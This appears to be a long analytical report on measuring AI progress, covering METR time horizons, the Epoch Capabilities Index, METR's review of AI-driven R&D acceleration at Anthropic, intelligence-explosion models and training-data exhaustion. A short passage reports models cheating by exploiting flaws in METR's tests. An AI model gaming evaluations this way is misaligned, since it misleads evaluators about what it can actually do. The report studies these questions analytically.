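The ECI has kept rising quickly. Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025 with an internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but it covers a different period and uses a different version of the index, so it is only slight evidence of a further speed-up.

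The two main measures seem to agree about the pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, a gain of 14 ECI points a year means the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, close to METR's own recent trend.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview looked like a break from the trend when METR added it in May, with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. However, Marcus pointed out that it was not far off trend on the ECI, which covers more kinds of task. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a one-off step with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is also based on models the company has not released.

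On November 20, METR published new results for public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers abilities that matter for AI research, which its title also describes as getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks than the original suite, and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

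In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him. The results matter for any forecast of automated AI research, because deciding what to test is a large part of that work. But they measure only how good models' judgment is now, and the tests would have to be repeated to show how fast it is improving.

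### Why the best models are hard to measure

METR can estimate where a model's success rate drops to 50% only if the model fails enough of the tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, but the newest models soon failed only a few of them. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

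A measurement can show that a model is much better than expected without showing how much better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, when the record was about five hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours, and the forecast already seemed much too conservative. Yet Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses.

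Small choices in the analysis also matter more for the most capable models. A METR note from March 2026 describes a correction that cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. An error like this makes the whole trend look steeper because it inflates the newest results most.

Cheating by models is another problem. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how evaluators detected and counted attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. Evaluators who count a suspicious run as a success may credit the model with work it didn't do, but if they count it as a failure, they may miss that it could have done the work without cheating.

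These problems affect 2026 most, but the earlier evidence also has flaws. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original data took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its models' scores by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

### Artificial tasks and a few human testers

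Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Its tasks are scored automatically, don't involve working with others, rarely require careful use of limited resources and seldom penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges all of this, but Witkin thinks it has been less open about the human side of the comparison, which depends on a very small and biased sample of people.

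This is a serious objection to reading a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of someone's job, but a weaker one to claims about the rate of progress. If METR's tasks were five times too easy at every length, every horizon would be five times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The bias would affect the doubling time only if it changed as tasks got longer or as models improved.

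METR treats its figures for how long each task takes a human as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on November 29, allowed for the small number of attempts, the people who failed, and the guesses for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used stronger people on the harder tasks. If METR did, the long tasks would appear shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR reports.

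Nguyen and Fithian examined whether equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans make it equally harder for AI. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

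Correcting for the flat stretch, where doublings were easier, should make the speed-up look larger, even if we take the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Models crossed most of that stretch between GPT-4 and o1, when the doubling time was longer. The faster doublings came afterwards, and each one represents a larger increase in difficulty.

### The 50% threshold

Marcus mainly objects that METR's chart sets a low bar by requiring only a 50% success rate. Unreliability has been a central weakness of generative AI, and a model at the top of the chart by that standard still has plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%.

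METR replies that the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, and that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks and be very sensitive to any broken ones. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. In the invented example above, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and β alone determines that ratio. In a January 2026 note, METR acknowledges that the estimates are not fully independent and that better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% figure.

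*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI with human reliability instead of a fixed success rate, because people fail at tasks too. It finds that the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. However, this measure depends on where the AI's success curve crosses the human one. If the two curves have similar slopes, a slight shift in either can move the crossing point a long way, so the 6.8-month figure is probably safer.

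The 50% horizon is a reasonable way to track the rate of progress, because a test distinguishes best between models at that success rate. But it is a poor guide to usefulness, because someone who hands over ten tasks and gets five good results still has to find out which five are good.

### Code and mathematics

All three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these fields, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check automatically.

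The ECI's results also depend on its mix of benchmarks. In Jaeho Lee's breakdown for Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, a lead equal to about seven weeks of progress at the current rate. Fable 5.1 would have ranked first on an index made only of software engineering tests.

METR's study of other domains is the main reply to this objection. METR estimated time horizons in areas including scientific questions, computer use and self-driving, and found trends similar to the one in software, though the absolute horizons varied widely and any single benchmark was noisy. In a discussion on the news site Transformer, Witkin answered that these benchmarks share too many faults to count as independent confirmation: many rely on guesses about how long the tasks take humans, the tasks are similarly artificial, and companies train hard for all of them.

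Witkin is right that errors with a common cause don't cancel out. But self-driving, which isn't a coding test, has improved quickly, and scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge real freelance projects, have also risen steeply. AI is probably improving quickly in many fields. There is much less evidence that progress has sped up outside code and mathematics, because few tests in other fields cover enough years to show a change of pace.

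### The tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam compares benchmark estimates with records of how employees at AI companies use AI. He estimates from the records that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

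Part of the gap comes from different definitions of human time. METR times people who are new to a project, as a freelancer would be. Naam notes that specialists may be up to ten times faster. If they are ten times faster, OpenAI's 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold.

The size of the gap between the benchmark and real work matters less than whether it is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant and the horizon doubled every four months, a forecast based on the benchmark would be about 20 months too early. If the gap keeps growing, progress in real work is slower than the benchmark suggests, and the forecast could be wrong by much more.

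OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks of two lengths in March and October. The horizons in the table are rough estimates, calculated by drawing METR's type of curve through each month's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
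| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold. The 80% figures are especially rough because they extrapolate to tasks far shorter than two hours. Still, they show how Naam can find slow progress at a company where success on two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled.

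The 80% horizon probably lags because agents fail at some kinds of task regardless of length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If a fifth of tasks are of a kind an agent can't do, its success rate can't exceed 80%, however short the tasks are. Raising the 80% horizon therefore depends on improving agents' weakest skills, but most benchmarks leave out the messy tasks that test them.

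Both comparisons have weaknesses. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures would understate progress if staff now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks to avoid. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from ECI-type scores, because METR can't measure the newest models reliably, so some of the widening gap may be an error in the conversion.

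A longer series of internal data would help settle the question. OpenAI has published figures for several months and Google for only one period. Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed.

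## Is AI speeding up its own development, and will the effect compound?

AI is very probably speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, where METR estimates that models now improve about twice as fast as they did until late 2025. The effect is much less certain to compound. It will compound only if each improvement in AI makes the next come sooner. That depends on how quickly useful ideas get harder to find, and on how much research needs computing power as well as thought.

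### Good's argument

From the claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. The argument needs four premises, though Good didn't spell out the last two:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing such machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine will be better at it than its makers.
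3. Each machine improves on its designer by enough to keep the process going, even as further improvements get harder to find.
4. Design depends mainly on intelligence, so shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results won't hold it back.

An AI that was superhuman only at AI research could start a cycle in which AI speeds up its own development. Few people dispute that such an AI could design a better successor. People disagree about whether the improvements would stay large enough to sustain the cycle and whether other necessary resources would run short.

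AI systems can keep designing better successors forever and still make only a limited total gain. Suppose a system designs a successor that is 20% better, that successor designs one 10% better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. The total gain never reaches 50%.

People also use "recursive self-improvement" for much weaker effects. Naam uses the term for a range of things, from tools for human researchers to a runaway loop. He thinks AI already helps researchers and engineers and that strong models already train smaller ones, but he sees no clear evidence of AI that improves itself without people.

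### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the present comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

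METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

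The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR set up the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Overall, METR judges that the true figure could easily be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If so, the whole speed-up came from better software (algorithms, data and training methods). Software progress must then have sped up by more than the overall factor of 1.9, because compute's contribution did not speed up. For example, if compute and software each supplied half of the earlier progress, software would have to improve 2.8 times as fast as before for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

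METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. By simple arithmetic, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

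METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

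METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of those limits changed several times during the assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Of the missing evidence, that analysis matters most for judging whether the effect will compound.

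METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR said the public version of the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

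### What AI still couldn't do

Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR found, as McCandlish summarizes it, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But Naam points out that the same data includes no cases in which AI completed a research task autonomously. People still set the direction and step in when the AI goes off track.

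METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions by AI would soon play a larger role. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to AI than the first quarter of the work was, but companies usually hand over the easiest work first.

### How much more productive are the researchers?

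In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its strongest internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

In METR's early-2025 trial, using AI made experienced software developers take 19% longer on their tasks, although they believed it had sped them up. METR (2026) thinks developers probably do work faster with newer tools, but its follow-up couldn't show by how much, because lower pay changed who took part and METR couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

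The amount of code engineers write looks like firmer evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, each researcher's total output must still have more than doubled, though others at METR disagree.

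AI progress also doesn't speed up as much as researchers do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if everyone worked four times as fast, progress would be only 1.75 times as fast, partly because training runs and experiments would take as long as before. If the relationship follows a power law, people would have to work about 5.6 times as fast to double the rate of progress. The essay's best guess is that people were actually working about 1.55 times as fast at the time, which would speed up progress by about 20%. If METR is right, either that guess was too low or researchers sped up a great deal over the summer.

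### Has Anthropic only caught up?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist instead attributes the break in Anthropic's scores to reasoning models, which gave OpenAI the same boost earlier, in 2024. If that is right, METR measured the delayed effect of a known improvement and mistook much of it for AI speeding up its own development.

This is plausible because the pace of progress can nearly double without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, when AI could do very little research. METR acknowledges that its estimate may be too high, partly because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, but OpenAI's progress on its own version of the index is only slightly above the industry's trend. If agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic,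 we would expect a larger effect at OpenAI.

The main problem for nostalgebraist's reading is how fast Anthropic is now improving. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Charts redrawn by dprkay show Anthropic gaining about 29 points a year since the break, which implies about 15 a year before it. If a point on Anthropic's index is about the same size as one on Epoch AI's (it may not be), Anthropic was already improving about as fast as the best reasoning models before the break, and then doubled its pace. A company can improve faster than the leaders while it is catching up, but Anthropic's models are now among the leaders. If catching up caused the break, Anthropic's pace should soon fall back to about 14 points a year.

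Another possibility is that Anthropic's scores jumped once with Mythos, its larger family of models. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule out a jump as the whole explanation. dprkay finds that a jump also fits well if the trend steepens at the same time to 1.63 times its earlier slope. That would still be a substantial acceleration, but smaller than METR's main estimate.

Mythos also arrived too late to explain a break in October 2025. A model has to help researchers for some time before their work affects a new model's scores, and training alone can take months. dprkay guesses that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

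Late arrival probably explains part of the 2025 break, and METR also thinks causes other than AI mattered then. Late arrival does less to explain the faster progress of mid-2026, when AI's contribution is most plausible.

### How much can agents do alone?

METR has also tested what AI can contribute to research without people. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon on a problem as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the researchers only with smaller budgets. The budget covers tokens, wages and computing power for experiments.

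METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The contest has produced ideas that larger developers now use, including Muon, a popular method for adjusting a model's weights during training. The agents started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Estimates from two of the most active human contributors imply that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

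After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated horizons of between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvements, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 70% of the best models' changes. A person with a $3,000 budget would be expected to cut training time by about 1.2%, or one second.

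Even if an agent is better value than a person for the first $3,000, a company would gain little by running it a hundred times. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent can reach only the low branches, and after it has picked those, another run finds very little. People are slower, but they can reach higher branches.

These results suggest that agents working alone had little effect on this kind of research in mid-2026. They don't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, where most of the benefit comes from people and AI working together. The test used older models than Anthropic's researchers had by October, and METR thinks its agents wasted money on experiments. METR expects that agents will eventually stop falling behind people at large budgets. The horizon would then no longer exist, and if that happened throughout AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

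### When does a speed-up compound?

Economists model research with an equation that makes Good's unstated premises explicit:

$$\text{rate of progress} = \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here A is software efficiency. If A doubles, developers can get the same performance from half the computation. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when effort rises. If λ is 0.6, doubling effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 29% unless effort rises.

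While people do the research, R grows only as fast as a company can hire. If AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. The rate of progress is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

In each case in the table, the first doubling of software efficiency takes eight months, in line with the older estimate of algorithmic progress. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient and would take 6.7 years at a constant pace.

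| λ | β | Effect on research effort when efficiency doubles | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Doubles | 0.93 | 5.0 years |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Doubles | 1.23 | 20 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Rises 1.41 times | 1.15 | 13 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | None | 1.41 | 50 years |

In the top row, the doublings keep getting shorter, and efficiency mathematically becomes infinite after about ten years, though physical limits would intervene long before that. But the acceleration is very slow at first, because the pace only doubles after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, or ten doublings. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, those ten doublings would take just over two years. So even if λ exceeds β, progress could accelerate gradually or abruptly, depending on the size of the gap.

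In the third row, research effort rises by only 41% when efficiency doubles, perhaps because people still have to do part of the work or because experiments need scarce chips. This smaller increase is enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown. With these exponents, progress accelerates only if the percentage growth rate of effort is at least 83% of that of efficiency.

METR's finding doesn't settle which row we are in, because one measured rise in the rate is consistent with either outcome. Even if λ is below β, a company that gives its staff much better tools will speed up once, then slow down again as ideas get harder to find.

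### What past research implies

Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, argues that AI could cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone. His argument relies partly on estimating the ratio of λ to β from the history of research. If progress is steady while research effort grows, the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty. The ratio then equals the number of times efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. A ratio above 1 means an explosion is possible.

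The answer depends heavily on whether we measure effort by headcount or computing power. The table compares the two, assuming that headcount doubles every year, the top of dprkay's guess for researchers working on AI capabilities, and that computing power grows fivefold a year, as training compute for frontier models does. The middle row uses the older estimate of algorithmic progress, and the other rows use Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year and the bottom of its 80% interval.

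| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Ratio if effort means headcount | Ratio if effort means compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.4 |

These figures are rough, since the computing power that companies use for experiments may not grow as fast as training compute. They still show how reasonable people can disagree about the same history. Davidson's case looks strong if researchers' time matters most, but if computing power matters most, it depends on the higher estimates of algorithmic progress. Some of that progress came from making models larger, which increased the Transformer's advantage, rather than from research.

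### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

Patel thinks this year's results in mathematics show what is about to happen in AI research. In about two years, AI went from struggling with high-school competitions to solving famous open problems, largely through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also sees mathematics as a preview.

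Patel expects the effect on AI research to be even larger, because AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models better and don't much care whether anyone can explain why a method works. An AI good at tackling one well-defined problem after another would therefore be more useful to them than to mathematicians.

His best example is the Transformer. Researchers had identified its central mechanism, attention, as useful well before the 2017 paper that introduced the design. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If many valuable ideas require only combining what is already known, a very large number of AIs doing research around the clock could find them quickly.

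The comparison is weak because a computer can check a proof cheaply and with near certainty, while finding out whether a training method works is often expensive. METR's note on expenditure horizons warns that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training to learn how a new pretraining algorithm performs on a frontier model. Small tests can also mislead. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a researcher who tried it only in small experiments would have seriously underrated it.

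METR expects, however, that some improvements to later training stages and some reductions in the cost of running models are cheap to test. Patel's argument is strongest for these improvements and weakest for new pretraining methods.

### Chips, experiments and a weak loop

Ege Erdil's main objection is that AI research needs computing power and experiments, which won't increase just because there are more automated researchers. If a company has a million automated researchers but only enough chips for a thousand large experiments, most of their ideas will go untested. In the NanoGPT runs, experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most attempts, although METR blames part of that on an inefficient set-up.

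Davidson replies that better researchers can get more from the same chips. They can choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop failures early. More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the hardware it has. This weakens Erdil's objection, but how much depends on how often results from small experiments hold for large models.

The evidence from Anthropic slightly favors Davidson. Progress sped up there without faster growth in training compute, and METR found no serious bottleneck for the coming year. However, a doubling of speed is a weak test of his view. Some of the gain may be a one-time result of AI using companies' spare ideas and improving badly chosen experiments, and chips might become the limit only at five or ten times the old pace.

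Some of the other inputs behind the speed-up can't keep growing as they have. Patel reports that among the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by coding-agent use, daily use per researcher rose from about $1,000 at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Three more doublings would bring it to more than $56,000. dprkay notes that even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of the list price, spending can double only a few more times. Reinforcement learning may also already use too much of the training compute for its share to double again. Cheaper models would ease the limit on spending, so the outcome again depends on how fast software efficiency grows.

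Naam concludes more specifically that the self-improvement loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. If a loop just strong enough to sustain itself has a strength of 1, the present one is at 0.1 to 0.2. An improvement of 10 units would lead to another 1 or 2, then a fraction of a unit, for a total of between 11 and 12.5. AI would contribute to its own improvement, but continued progress would depend on something else.

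Naam cites OpenAI's records, in which agents succeeded without human help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. To improve itself autonomously, an AI would have to complete a great many such tasks in sequence. If each task succeeded 86% of the time and no one corrected the failures, a sequence of ten would succeed about 22% of the time.

This is a good argument against fully autonomous research today, but it is weaker as a forecast because gains in reliability compound too. An agent that succeeded at 98% of the same tasks would complete a chain of ten about 82% of the time. Agents can also notice and correct some of their own mistakes. The loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work, so a weak loop in 2026 could be much stronger by 2028. Naam also calls for better data.

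If METR is right that AI has raised Anthropic's pace by about 70%, it's also harder to believe that the loop is as weak as 0.1. Both estimates can be right if most of the gain came from adopting AI tools for the first time and improving those tools adds little. Staff said they were twice as productive with the newer model as with the one before, which suggests that improving the tools still helps, but these reports are METR's weakest evidence.

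### Measurements that would decide the question

The most useful measurement would be another year of scores like those METR used, from several companies, along with each company's compute spending and headcount. The pace of progress should keep rising without faster growth in spending or headcount if AI's contribution compounds, but it should level off if companies have only adopted a better tool.

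A year may not be enough to tell whether the effect is compounding. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise the pace by only about 26%, and METR's current confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to reveal a change that small. An abrupt explosion would be easy to see but would leave little time to respond.

Companies could test the dispute between Davidson and Erdil by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power and AI assistance, then comparing how much each team improves a model. Erdil's bottleneck is weak if teams with many more AI researchers but the same chips make much faster progress, and strong if those teams soon stall. The companies could also check how often the methods that work best in small experiments still work best at full scale, though they probably know this already from their own training runs.

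METR could repeat its expenditure test with each new model, on several problems that developers haven't trained the model to solve. Horizons that stayed in the thousands of dollars would support Naam's argument. If they grew to millions, agents would be doing work that companies now pay whole teams to do.

Some of the necessary data already exists. METR examined Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, experiments and autonomous contributions, but the public can't see most of those records. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

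## How much human-written text is there, and how far can it be stretched?

The public web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of text, and perhaps a fifth of that is good enough to train on. If developers' need for text keeps doubling every year, they will have used all of it by about 2028. They can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times, preventing overfitting and filtering less strictly, but each method would probably delay the shortage by only a year or two.

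### The data-exhaustion argument

The argument that AI progress must slow for lack of text has three premises:

1. A better model needs more training data.
2. The stock of public human-written text is finite and grows slowly.
3. No other kind of data will do as well.

If all three are true, progress slows at data exhaustion, when developers have trained models on all the usable public human-written text. The argument also assumes that text is used up once a model has trained on it.

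At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known version of the argument that training data is running out. He said pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing while data does not, as "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that "we've achieved peak data, and there will be no more", according to a transcript in xiyuanyang-code's *Pre training Is Dead*. In an earlier interview, while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist, he had called the data situation "still quite good", according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*.

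The comparison with fossil fuel is imperfect because burning oil destroys it, whereas anyone can copy a file. The Decoder suggests that Sutskever's real concern was the knowledge in the text, which copying doesn't increase. Low (2024) notes that Sutskever also said in the talk that existing data could still take AI further.

### Estimating the stock

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the most widely cited estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised June 2024). They estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These figures imply a total of about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

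Epoch AI then adjusts its estimate for quality and repetition. Based on studies of filtering, it estimates that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. Developers can also train on good text more than once, which is equivalent to having two to five times as much of it. The adjusted estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

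Only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens are distinct, which is a fifth of the 510 trillion. The rest are repeats. Because the 300 trillion total already includes repetition, assuming that developers could go through it four times counts the same gain twice.

Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate was that Common Crawl held 130 trillion tokens, with an upper bound of about 260 trillion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) later used a copy of everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023, which came to 240 trillion tokens. That copy includes duplicates, so its size is compatible with the median estimate, but the stock may be somewhat larger than 130 trillion.

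The claim that the stock grows slowly, also part of the second premise, has good support. Villalobos and colleagues assume it grows by 0% to 10% a year. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, use growth figures of 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for pretraining compute.

### When developers would use it all

Under the Chinchilla rule, the need for text grows with the square root of compute, so a fourfold increase in compute each year doubles the need. Meta trained Llama 3, one of the largest models with a published figure, on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Getting from there to 300 trillion takes a 20-fold increase:

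$$\log_2 \frac{300}{15} \approx 4.3 \text{ years}$$

This gives a date in 2028. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes 3.7 years. Villalobos and colleagues reach the same median more carefully, by averaging two projections of data needs, one from past growth in datasets and one from expected growth in compute. Their 80% interval for full use runs from 2026 to 2032.

The date when the text runs out depends little on the size of the stock. The calculation gives 2.7 years for 100 trillion usable tokens and 6.1 years for 1,000 trillion, so a tenfold uncertainty about the stock moves the date by only about 3.3 years. Likewise, any method that doubles the supply delays exhaustion by only one year.

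Overtraining small models uses up the text sooner. Epoch AI calculates that it would run out in 2027 if developers exceed the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of 5, and in 2025 if by a factor of 100. The larger version of Llama 3 exceeded the ratio tenfold.

The 2022 version of the forecast put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text several times raised it again. 凤凰网's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026) still cited the revised range in August 2026. The first forecast failed because researchers learned to use more of the existing text, and they could do so again.

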